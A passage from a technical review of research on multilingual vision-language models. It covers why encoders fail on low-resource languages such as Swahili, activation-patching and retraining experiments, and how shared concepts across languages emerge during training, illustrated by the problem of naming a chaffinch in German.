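The table understates the gap, since choosing among 35 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. When the researchers used 100 classes for every language that had at least 100, OpenCLIP scored 94.1% in English and 26.3% in the group of languages with 101 to 333 classes.

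How a model learned its languages made a large difference. OpenCLIP learned from captioned images on the web, and its accuracy in a language closely followed the amount of data in that language. M-CLIP learned by distillation, in which a multilingual text encoder learns to give a translated caption the same vector that an English CLIP gives the original. It did better than OpenCLIP in the two groups with the fewest classes but much worse in English. NLLB-SigLIP, whose text encoder came from a translation system for 200 languages, had the smallest gap.

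Geigle and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy in individual languages. They added small trainable layers to the text encoder of a smaller OpenCLIP model and trained them on 100,000 machine-translated captions per language. With the best of three training methods, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 38.7% in Sinhala and from 0.7% to 24.7% in Lao, but fell from 47.8% to 45.9% in German and from 40.9% to 33.6% in Chinese. They suggest that tying a language to English helps if the model represents that language poorly but hurts if the model already represents it well. The machine-translated captions may also have been worse than the German and Chinese text the model had already learned from.

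Newer encoders are better on average. In *Clipstral*, the new model found the right caption for 62.7% of pictures, averaged over 36 languages, compared with 59.3% for the largest MetaCLIP-2. These averages don't show how well either model does in its weakest languages.

### Erasing the language

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the remaining gap. They tested MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP 2 on 1,000 pictures from XM3600, a collection that native speakers captioned separately in each language. For each picture, the encoder had to find the right caption among those in one language.

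Their high-resource languages were English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. The low-resource ones were Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. "Low-resource" here means that a language has a small share of web data, not that it has few speakers. Hindi accounts for 0.27% of the pages in one very large web collection, compared with 3.9% for German.

MetaCLIP-2 found the right caption for 78.1% of the pictures in the high-resource languages and 44.1% in the low-resource ones. SigLIP 2 scored 63.3% and 21.7%. German was MetaCLIP-2's best language, at 86.5%, but SigLIP 2 scored only 33.7% in German, against 78.2% in French. SigLIP 2's low score is unlikely to reflect a general difficulty with German, since mSigLIP, an earlier multilingual model from the same family, scored 86.3%.

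Capitalisation might explain the anomaly. SigLIP 2's developers converted all training text to lower case, but German capitalises every noun. If an evaluation skipped the conversion, the model would receive unfamiliar tokens for nouns, the words that matter most here. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

The wider gap could come from a part of the vector that encodes the language, like the centroids in VLMs. A simple classifier could tell which of 13 languages a caption was in from its final MetaCLIP-2 vector with 99.8% accuracy, so the vector does encode language. If this language signal pushed low-resource captions away from their pictures, removing it should bring them closer.

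Han and colleagues removed it with a method called LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while making the languages indistinguishable to any linear classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to 5% or less, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. Retrieval hardly changed:

| Vectors | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource (%) | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource (%) | SigLIP 2, high-resource (%) | SigLIP 2, low-resource (%) |
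|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Language erased | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions erased | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

Erasing 12 random directions had about the same effect, so the small changes weren't specific to language. A second method, which removed up to 128 directions, did not help the low-resource languages either.

Part of this result follows from the task. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with two Swahili captions. If all Swahili vectors contain the same language component, that component adds nearly the same amount to both similarities, so the first caption ranks higher with or without it. Searching from a caption to the pictures would be a stricter test, because the component could be more similar to some pictures than to others.

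The test also covers only what a linear classifier can detect. The researchers trained a small network to erase language information of any kind, but a new classifier could still identify the language of a MetaCLIP-2 caption 97.5% of the time. Retrieval in low-resource languages fell from 44.1% to 27.3%, perhaps because the network had damaged the vectors.

### Replacing the summary state

If the language signal in the final vector does not cause the failure, the failure must arise earlier. MetaCLIP-2's text encoder passes a caption through 24 layers, which Han and colleagues call blocks. A special token at the end of the caption collects information from the words before it, so its state serves as a summary of the caption. After the last block, a projector turns this state alone into the caption's final vector.

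The researchers used activation patching to find out where the summary goes wrong. They ran the English caption of a picture through the encoder and saved its summary state three blocks before the projector. Then they ran the Swahili caption of the same picture and replaced its summary state at that point with the English one. The last three blocks ran as usual on the English summary state and the unchanged states of the Swahili words.

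With this change, the encoder matched 69.1% of the pictures to the right Swahili caption, up from 22.1%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the summary state of a French caption and with the average state of captions in all six high-resource languages:

| Language | Original (%) | English summary (%) | French summary (%) | Average of six summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.1 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 88.0 |
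| Filipino | 39.9 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 91.8 |

A swap in the last block would be uninformative. The projector uses only the summary, so inserting the English summary there would give the English caption's score, 69.4%, whatever the Swahili caption contained. The swap was made three blocks earlier, where the model still had to process the inserted state alongside the Swahili words, so the score could have been much lower.

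Another control replaced the summary with that of a randomly chosen English caption. Average accuracy in the low-resource languages fell from 44.1% to 7.7%. An inserted state therefore has to describe the right picture to help, and giving the later blocks an English-like state isn't enough. Random numbers of the same overall size lowered accuracy even more, to 1.6%.

The researchers also replaced the state of a word in the middle of the caption instead of the summary's. In the last block this had no effect, as expected. Three blocks before the projector, it raised accuracy in the low-resource languages from 44.1% to 49.6%, compared with 73.4% when they replaced the summary's state. So most of the relevant information is in the summary by then, but the later blocks still use a little information from the other tokens. The French results show that the source doesn't have to be English.

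SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern. The English summary raised its average in the low-resource languages from 21.7% to 66.6%, and a random English caption lowered it to 5.2%. Similar swaps also worked in AltCLIP, NLLB-CLIP and mSigLIP, which build their summaries differently.

The Swahili result nearly matches the score of the English captions alone (69.1% against 69.4%). The last blocks and the projector can evidently handle a good summary even when Swahili words surround it, so the main damage must occur before the summary reaches them. Bengali scored ten points higher than the English captions alone, which suggests that the last blocks added useful information from the Bengali words.

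The same swap after the encoder's first few blocks raised the average only from 44.1% to 45.5%. At that depth, the summary contains little information from the caption, and later blocks fill it from the Swahili words. The problem therefore builds up as the encoder processes the caption, rather than coming from a single faulty state at the start.

### More languages or more description?

Han and colleagues explain the success of the six-language average geometrically. If the summaries of the same content in different languages surround a common centre, their average should lie closer to that centre than any single summary does.

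A simpler explanation is that the captions differ in content. A different person described the picture in each language, rather than translating an existing caption, so one caption might mention the dog and another the red door behind it. An average of six captions can therefore identify a picture better than a single caption, even if language plays no role. Ye and colleagues found such differences in the details mentioned when they compared captions across languages. The quality of the captions also seems to vary, since MetaCLIP-2 matched 84.4% of the pictures to the right caption in French but only 69.4% in English.

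A related experiment supports this explanation. The researchers averaged the final vectors of the captions in the six high-resource languages, without swapping any states. On XM3600, this raised MetaCLIP-2's accuracy from an average of 78.1% for the separate languages to more than 95%. On Flickr30k-200, where the captions are professional translations of the same English sentence, averaging was no better than using the English captions alone. MetaCLIP-2 scored 83.9% with the average vector and 86.3% with English, and SigLIP 2 scored 86.2% and 86.4%.

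Much of the rise from 69.1% to 88.0% in Swahili may therefore come from the extra description. Repeating the swap with translated captions would show how much. Dumas and colleagues' averages in Llama 2 did not have this problem because they combined words for the same simple noun.

### Retraining the first blocks

Activation patching needs a caption of the same picture in another language, so it can diagnose the failure but not fix it in practice. Han and colleagues therefore retrained the first four blocks of the text encoder in MetaCLIP-2 and the first three in SigLIP 2, leaving the later blocks, the projector and the image encoder unchanged. Correcting the early blocks should be enough to improve retrieval if the later ones work well when they receive good input.

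The training used captions without pictures. The researchers took English captions from a pool of one million and had a language model, GLM-5.1, translate them into the other ten languages. For each caption, they averaged the original encoder's final vectors over all 11 languages. They then trained the early blocks to bring each version of the caption close to this average and away from the averages of other captions.

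| Language | MetaCLIP-2, before (%) | MetaCLIP-2, after (%) | SigLIP 2, before (%) | SigLIP 2, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.5 | 86.8 | 33.7 | 43.8 |
| Swahili | 22.1 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 35.7 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 69.0 | 30.2 | 42.7 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 52.9 | 33.6 | 38.5 |

The average for the low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 38.8% in SigLIP 2, and the high-resource languages improved slightly. On Babel-ImageNet, which tests single nouns instead of captions, the low-resource average rose by 6.3 and 9.5 points respectively. The improvement required text in the low-resource languages. When the researchers retrained SigLIP 2 on the six high-resource languages alone, low-resource accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 38% to 16%.

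The retraining also changed the later blocks' states, although it did not change those blocks. To measure this, the researchers calculated how far a caption's summary in language L lies from its English counterpart after each block:

distance = average of [1 − cos(summary in L, summary in English)]

After MetaCLIP-2's last block, the distance for low-resource languages fell from 0.52 to 0.26. It had been 0.12 greater than the distance for the other high-resource languages, and this difference shrank to 0.02.

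This result is consistent with the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence than the swaps. Training on translations could improve retrieval whatever the original fault was, as Geigle and colleagues' added layers did in OpenCLIP. The retraining also changed the states of all the words in the caption, so the improvement can't be attributed to the summary alone.

The distances don't account for the whole gap either. After retraining, low-resource summaries were nearly as close to English as high-resource ones, but MetaCLIP-2 still scored 26 points lower in the low-resource languages (53.7% against 79.8%). A summary can be close to its English counterpart and still lack the detail needed to tell one picture from another.

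### Where the failure shows and what caused it

Han and colleagues limit their causal claim to trained encoders, where the failure appears in the summary state as it passes through the blocks, and changing that state can repair it. They don't claim to know why training produced the failure, and they acknowledge that the projector and the image encoder may contribute to the gap.

A shortage of data is one possible cause. Among the ten non-English languages, those with a smaller share of web pages tended to have summaries further from the English ones after the first few blocks. The rank correlation was −0.88 in MetaCLIP-2 and −0.64 in SigLIP 2. But languages with less text also tend to have lower-quality text and less suitable tokenizers, and ten languages are too few to separate these effects.

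Tokenization could also matter on its own. SigLIP 2 needs 59% to 183% more tokens for a text in the low-resource languages than for the same text in English. German needs only 31% more, but SigLIP 2 still did badly in it. Deciding between the explanations would require training encoders from scratch while varying one factor at a time.

All the swaps and distance measurements use the same 1,000 pictures, so they do not independently confirm each other. The researchers also did not repeat the retraining to see how much the results vary between runs.

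### The same peak in a different place

A caption gets a single vector, which can't show which part of a picture the caption matches. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) compared individual words with individual image patches instead. The study used two OpenCLIP models, 210 photographs of street scenes, and 11 nouns such as "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic sign" in 13 languages. The image encoder computes the same patch vectors whatever the word's language, so any difference between languages has to come from the text encoder.

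For each word, the researchers calculated its similarity to every patch, which gives a map of where in the picture the word fits best. They marked the regions of high similarity and compared them with the regions for the English word:

overlap = patches in both regions / patches in either region

If each region covers ten patches and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The researchers also divided the highest similarity anywhere on the map by the highest similarity on the English map. The low-resource languages in this study were Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish:

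| Measure | Languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the English region | high-resource | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Overlap with the English region | low-resource | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Highest similarity relative to English | high-resource | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Highest similarity relative to English | low-resource | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A word in a low-resource language matches some part of the picture almost as strongly as the English word does, but often a different part. A system that accepts any match with high similarity would miss this error. De Curtò and colleagues suggest searching for the same object in two languages and rejecting the result if the two words match different regions.

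The larger model's image encoder has about seven times as many parameters, and its text encoder is also larger. Its overlap with English was 0.03 higher for Arabic, but 0.06 lower for Basque and 0.08 lower for Luxembourgish. The researchers attribute this to training data. Arabic is well represented in the web collection used to train OpenCLIP, so a larger model has something to learn from, whereas Basque and Luxembourgish are rare. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only three languages and two models.

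The near-constant peak is hard to interpret because similarities in these encoders fall within a narrow range. Even the word for an object that isn't in the picture might reach 90% of the English peak, and the study has no baseline for absent objects. It also uses the English region as the standard without checking it against the object's true position. Errors in the English region could cause some of the disagreement, but they wouldn't explain why the low-resource languages agree with English less than the others do.

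### Reaching the concept and reaching the word

The encoder fails at the input stage with Swahili captions, because it doesn't map the text close to the matching picture in the shared space. Llama's difficulty with the chaffinch was at least partly in output, since it could interpret "Buchfink" but not produce it. The closest text-only counterpart to the Swahili failure is Aya 23's trouble mapping Telugu words to concepts.

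An image-text encoder doesn't generate text, so it can't fail in the way Llama did. MetaCLIP-2's 86.5% for German captions is therefore weak evidence about whether a VLM could name birds in German. SigLIP 2's low Swahili scores are also weak evidence about a VLM that uses its image encoder, because their direct cause lies in the text encoder, which the VLM doesn't use. The VLM's own language model has to connect Swahili words to the picture, and may do so better or worse.

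Encoders could still help explain the German result. A researcher could give MetaCLIP-2 photographs of chaffinches and the candidate names "Buchfink", "Gimpel", "Goldammer" and "Grünfink", then repeat the test with the English and Latin names. If the encoder did equally well in all three languages, the web would contain enough images with German captions to link the bird to its name, and a lack of such images would be a less likely explanation for a VLM's failure to write "Buchfink". If it did well only in English and Latin, German captions may name the species too rarely for any model to learn the link from pictures.

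## Training experiments that create or repair a shared concept

Even if German captions rarely name the chaffinch, a model could learn to caption its photograph "Buchfink" by combining the English name for the picture with the German translation of that name, each learned separately. Outsiders seldom know which captions a finished model was trained on, so they can't tell whether this happened. Researchers who train a model themselves can withhold captions in some languages and test how well it captions images in those languages.

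### Captions in languages that had none

Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, trained VLMs of four sizes, from 0.4 to 11.2 billion parameters, on data in six languages. Only English and German had image captions, 32 million in total for 10 million web images. French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese appeared only in translations from English. The data had 105 million translation pairs, including those between English and German.

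These models have an encoder, which processes the picture and the instruction, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's states as it generates text. In the translation task, the encoder also receives the English sentence. The decoder is trained to caption pictures only in English and German, and to produce Spanish only when translating. To caption a picture in Spanish, it has to generate Spanish words from the encoder's states for a picture.

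The researchers tested this on photographs from XM3600. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption's wording matches captions by people and gives distinctive words more weight. Left to themselves, the models wrote in English or German. When the researchers supplied the first few words, such as "La photo montre" ("The photo shows"), the larger models continued in the right language. These are the average scores for the four languages without captions:

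| Model size | Decoder | Score without the opening words | Score with the opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | Florence-2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 billion | Florence-2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 3.5 billion | Gemma 2 | 0.8 | 24.1 |
| 11.2 billion | Gemma 2 | 0.9 | 26.6 |

The ability seems to appear between 1.0 and 3.5 billion parameters, but the decoder also changes between those sizes. The two smaller models use the decoder of Florence-2, a small English VLM, and the two larger ones use Gemma 2. Increasing the size from 3.5 to 11.2 billion parameters with Gemma 2 added only 2.5 points.

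Spravil and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a correct caption. For Spanish and Chinese captions they found

loss ≈ 12.47 × P^(−0.07) × S^(−0.04) × T^(0.44)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of training examples, and T is the model's loss on Spanish and Chinese before the experiment. A low T means the model already had some ability in these languages. According to the formula, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 5% and doubling the examples lowers it by about 3%. Moving from Florence-2 (T = 10.44) to Gemma 2 (T = 6.02) lowers the loss by more than a fifth. An earlier version of the paper, *Florenz* (2025), left T out and concluded that size mattered most.

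The formula is based on 16 training runs with only two values of T. The decoders also differ in more than their knowledge of languages, since the researchers froze Gemma 2's layers but trained Florence-2's. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the languages beforehand.

Still, the captions are hard to explain without some shared state. If a model needed a separate route from pictures to each language, a few French words at the start could not have given it one. The captions were also about as good as could be expected. Fine-tuning the largest model on captions in all six languages raised its score from 26.6 to 46.3 in the four languages, from 39.3 to 79.3 in English, and from 20.1 to 39.4 in German. Before fine-tuning, its score in the four languages was already 57% of the later one, versus 50% in English and 51% in German. However, the fine-tuning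 captions in the four languages were machine translations, which may have lowered the later score.

A weakness of the design is that the translations also came with pictures. The researchers used CLIP to pair each English sentence with images that roughly fitted it, so the models were trained on French and Chinese sentences alongside these images and may have learned some direct links between them. Training with unrelated pictures, or none, would show how much this helped. Longer training did not strengthen the effect in *Florenz*, where tripling the training steps reduced the largest model's score in the four languages from 26.6 to 17.7. Perhaps more training in English and German tied the pictures more closely to those two languages.

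This result is compatible with that of Gideoni and colleagues, whose model could rarely name pizza after they removed the concept from every caption. Here only the language was missing, and a picture of a pizza still had English and German captions. A model may need captions to link a picture to a concept, and then be able to express that concept in a language it knows only from text. If so, English captions that name the chaffinch, together with text that translates "chaffinch" as "Buchfink", might be enough for a model to name the pictured bird in German.

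Neither version of the paper tests species names, but one example comes close. For a photograph of pelicans on a wooden dock, the largest model mentioned pelicans in English and Chinese. In German it wrote of a "white bird", in French of "two birds of the same species", in Spanish of a "black and white bird" and in Russian of a "white swan". The training data had captions in German but not in Chinese, so captions in a language were neither necessary nor sufficient for the right name here. After longer training and fine-tuning, the model wrote "Drei Pelikane" (three pelicans) in German for what appears to be the same photograph. This is only one picture, but the Russian answer, "white swan", resembles Llama's "Goldammer".

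### An image encoder mapped into a sentence space

Another approach is to start with a space that languages already share and add pictures to it. Meta's SONAR is a text model that turns a sentence into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Its decoder can turn that vector back into a sentence in any supported language. A newer version, OmniSONAR, covers 1,500 written languages.

Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extended this space to images and videos and called the result V-SONAR. They took an existing image encoder from Meta, the Perception Encoder, added a small projector, and trained both to minimise

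loss = (1 / N) × Σᵢ |f(pictureᵢ) − g(captionᵢ)|²

Here f is the image encoder with its projector, and g is SONAR's text encoder, which stayed fixed during training. Training used 12 million captioned images, then 2 million videos with machine-written captions, and finally 200,000 videos with human-checked captions.

This loss requires the picture's vector to match the caption's vector, unlike CLIP's contrastive loss, and the decoder depends on that match. When the researchers added a contrastive term, the model found the right video for 52.4% of descriptions instead of 49.0%, but the captions it wrote got slightly worse. They suggest that the term pushed the vectors out of the region where the decoder can use them.

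A linear mapping was nearly enough. With the image encoder frozen and only a linear layer trained, the average cosine similarity between videos and their captions was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the full method. The decoder's captions were also nearly as good. The Perception Encoder had already learned to match pictures with text, so its vectors probably had much the same geometry as SONAR's, and the new training mostly had to align the two sets of coordinates.

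Qiu and colleagues then gave these picture vectors to the Large Concept Model (LCM), which predicts the next sentence vector, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token. Although the LCM was trained only on English text, it described videos fairly well without further training. On two collections, its descriptions scored 25.5 and 18.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference texts. Perception LM 8B, a VLM of similar size, scored 27.4 and 20.8.

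This is close to interchangeability in the strict sense, since the LCM used a picture's vector in place of a sentence's, although it had only ever received sentence vectors before. It did much worse on photographs from MSCOCO, scoring 18.0 against 36.3. It described one photograph of a motorcyclist as "a man riding a red-colored bike on a red-colored motorbike" and added a bridge, a rug and a roof.

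The picture vectors also contained visual information that a caption would leave out, and the LCM used it when summarising videos. When the researchers decoded each clip's vector into a sentence and gave the LCM that sentence's vector instead, its summaries got worse, most of all for long videos.

For the multilingual test, the researchers fine-tuned the LCM on M3IT, a large collection of image and video tasks. They compared the resulting model, V-LCM, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Perception LM 8B in 62 languages, averaging ROUGE-L over six datasets. V-LCM scored highest in every language except Dutch. Its lead was small in French and large in languages such as Burmese, Tajik and Telugu. In Urdu and Tamil, which Perception LM does not support, the other models produced no usable answers.

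The comparison favours V-LCM because it was trained on M3IT's training set and so had learned the expected form of the answers. The exception among the six datasets was ImageNet, where V-LCM did not have a consistent lead. That result matters more here because ImageNet, where the task is to say what a single picture shows, is the closest of the six to a naming test. The researchers think the other models had trained on more of ImageNet, which is plausible because it is so widely used.

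They did not test species names, and a single vector for a whole sentence may store them poorly. The original SONAR, which V-LCM uses, had an error rate of 1.4% when searching for translations across 200 languages. The rate rose to 15.3% when the researchers added deliberately similar wrong sentences. OmniSONAR's error rate on this harder test was 6.1%. Two sentences that differ only in naming a chaffinch or a bullfinch would be similarly hard to tell apart.

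V-SONAR shows that training can build a shared space for pictures and many languages, but this doesn't mean that Llama or Qwen has one, since their training never required them to map pictures to a language-neutral target. Such a target can also help with text alone. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and Tsiamas report that a language model trained only on English text could handle thousands of languages when given OmniSONAR's vectors.

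### When languages begin to share

Ordinary language models develop shared concepts without such a target. To find out when, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a text-only model for European and some other languages.

They used the averaging method of Dumas and colleagues on 256 pairs of nouns, such as "skirt" and "mill". While the model translated the first noun, they replaced its state for that word with an average of its states for the second noun. The average came from translations between up to 42 other language pairs. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the complete word for the second noun in the target language.

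The method worked from early in training. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, the model produced the intended word at least as often as when it translated that word normally. The researchers also compared the averages, which contained no English, with states from a task in which the model only copied an English word. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English states did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. This is evidence against the view of Schut and colleagues that the concept is essentially English, at least for EuroLLM, whose training text was half English for most of training.

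Some apparent gains came from ambiguous words rather than better translation. The model normally translated the French "avocat", which can mean lawyer or avocado, as "avocado". With the average over many languages, it wrote "attorney", which happened to be the answer in the word list. Averaging removes the avocado meaning because most of the languages have separate words for lawyer and avocado.

The results for rare words are the most relevant to the chaffinch. With the averaged states, the model made more errors on less frequent words and almost never got some of them right. Frequency mattered much less in normal translation. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, the averages did worse than normal translation. Körner and colleagues conclude that the model's states for rare concepts align poorly across languages. The model may also not have known the rare word in some languages, such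 as Estonian or Finnish, so that poor states from those languages made the average worse. In either case, a model can translate a rare noun between two languages without having a good common state for it across all the languages.

The model's wrong answers were often close in meaning to the correct word. It wrote "dress" for "skirt", or a more general word, such as "drink" for "liquor". The test words came from a general list of nouns, so the experiment doesn't test the names of similar species.

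Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found slower development in BLOOM. They chose 200 word meanings, such as "house" and "earthquake", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated the sentences into BLOOM's other languages. In each language, they measured how well the activity of each neuron in the model's MLPs distinguished sentences containing a meaning from those without it. If the languages share neurons, a neuron that detects the meaning "house" well in English should also detect it well in Spanish.

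After 1,000 training steps, the scores in different languages matched only weakly. By step 400,000 they matched much better, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet. At the early checkpoint, the researchers could identify a text's language from the states of any layer. Later this became harder in the first and middle layers, but not in the last ones. They propose that a model first stores "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, then merges them because it has limited room. When they manipulated concept neurons identified from Spanish text, the trained model produced coherent English text.

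The two accounts differ on whether training begins with an early stage of separate storage, but they may cover different periods. If EuroLLM's checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first comes after about 150 billion tokens, when such a stage could already be over. EuroLLM's training data also included translated sentence pairs from the start. Its final training stage used translations between many languages instead of mainly to and from English, and in that stage its translation improved most for languages with less data.

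Neither experiment involved pictures. Riemenschneider and Frank used only meanings with at least 100 example sentences in English, which excludes the names of most songbirds. If merging depends on how often a word appears in training, the representations of "Buchfink" and "chaffinch" could still be separate at the end of training, long after those of "Haus" and "house" have merged.

### Retraining the layers that read the question

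Repairing a finished VLM is cheaper than training a new one, especially if only a few layers need to change. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, looked for those layers in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. For each layer, they measured the share R of neurons that were active for questions in each of six languages, and then how much that share varied:

variation = average over the languages of (R − mean R)²

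A layer with high variation treats the languages differently. The first five layers stood out, so the researchers trained only these, about 16% of the language model's parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version. The training task was to translate questions about pictures into English, with the picture present. They compared this with training all layers on picture questions in several languages, which took about seven times as long. These are LLaVA's scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, in percent:

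| Language | Original model | First five layers trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.6 | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| Turkish | 42.4 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| Russian | 54.8 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| Portuguese | 61.1 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| Chinese | 58.1 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| English | 64.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 |

Arabic and Turkish, the weakest languages, gained nearly ten points each, and English lost almost nothing. On a second test, Arabic and Turkish gained five and seven points, but Portuguese and Chinese got slightly worse. The two kinds of training also used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that choosing the right layers made the difference.

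Prompting LLaVA to translate the question into English internally lowered its Arabic score from 34.6% to 22.2%. The model evidently could not process Arabic well enough to follow the instruction, and training its early layers addressed that weakness. Retraining the first blocks of image-text encoders similarly improved results in Swahili.

Fan and colleagues trained the model to turn other languages into English, but Llama already understood "Buchfink". The corresponding repair for the chaffinch would train the late layers to turn English into German. A multiple-choice test does not require the model to produce a foreign noun, and the main results include no German and no species names.

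### How many languages the captions must cover

These experiments differ on how much multilingual image data a model needs. V-LCM's lead in low-resource languages came largely from a sentence space that already covered them. Spravil and colleagues obtained usable French and Chinese captions from a model trained on English and German captions, but the best results came after fine-tuning on captions in every language. *TowerVision*, by Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues, compared training data, image encoders and language models, and found that good image-text data in many languages helped substantially.

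Average scores can hide failures in individual languages. *Centurio* (2025), a study of what drives multilingual ability in VLMs, gives separate results for more than 30 languages, and in one set of results its Qwen-based model's scores ranged from 2.1 to 79.1. Averages can also hide failures on individual words, such as the names of rare species, and none of these studies reports how well a model names rare species after a change in its training data.

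A small experiment could fill this gap. A researcher could choose 200 birds that a VLM names correctly in English but not in German, then fine-tune its language model, without pictures, on German text that gives both names for 100 of them. If the model could then name photographs of those 100 birds in German, it must connect the pictures to the German words through something the pictures share with the English names. If it also improved on the other 100, it had probably already known many of the German names but lacked practice in producing them. Khan and colleagues' results on fish, where models seemed to learn each pair of names separately, suggest that the model would improve little on these other birds.
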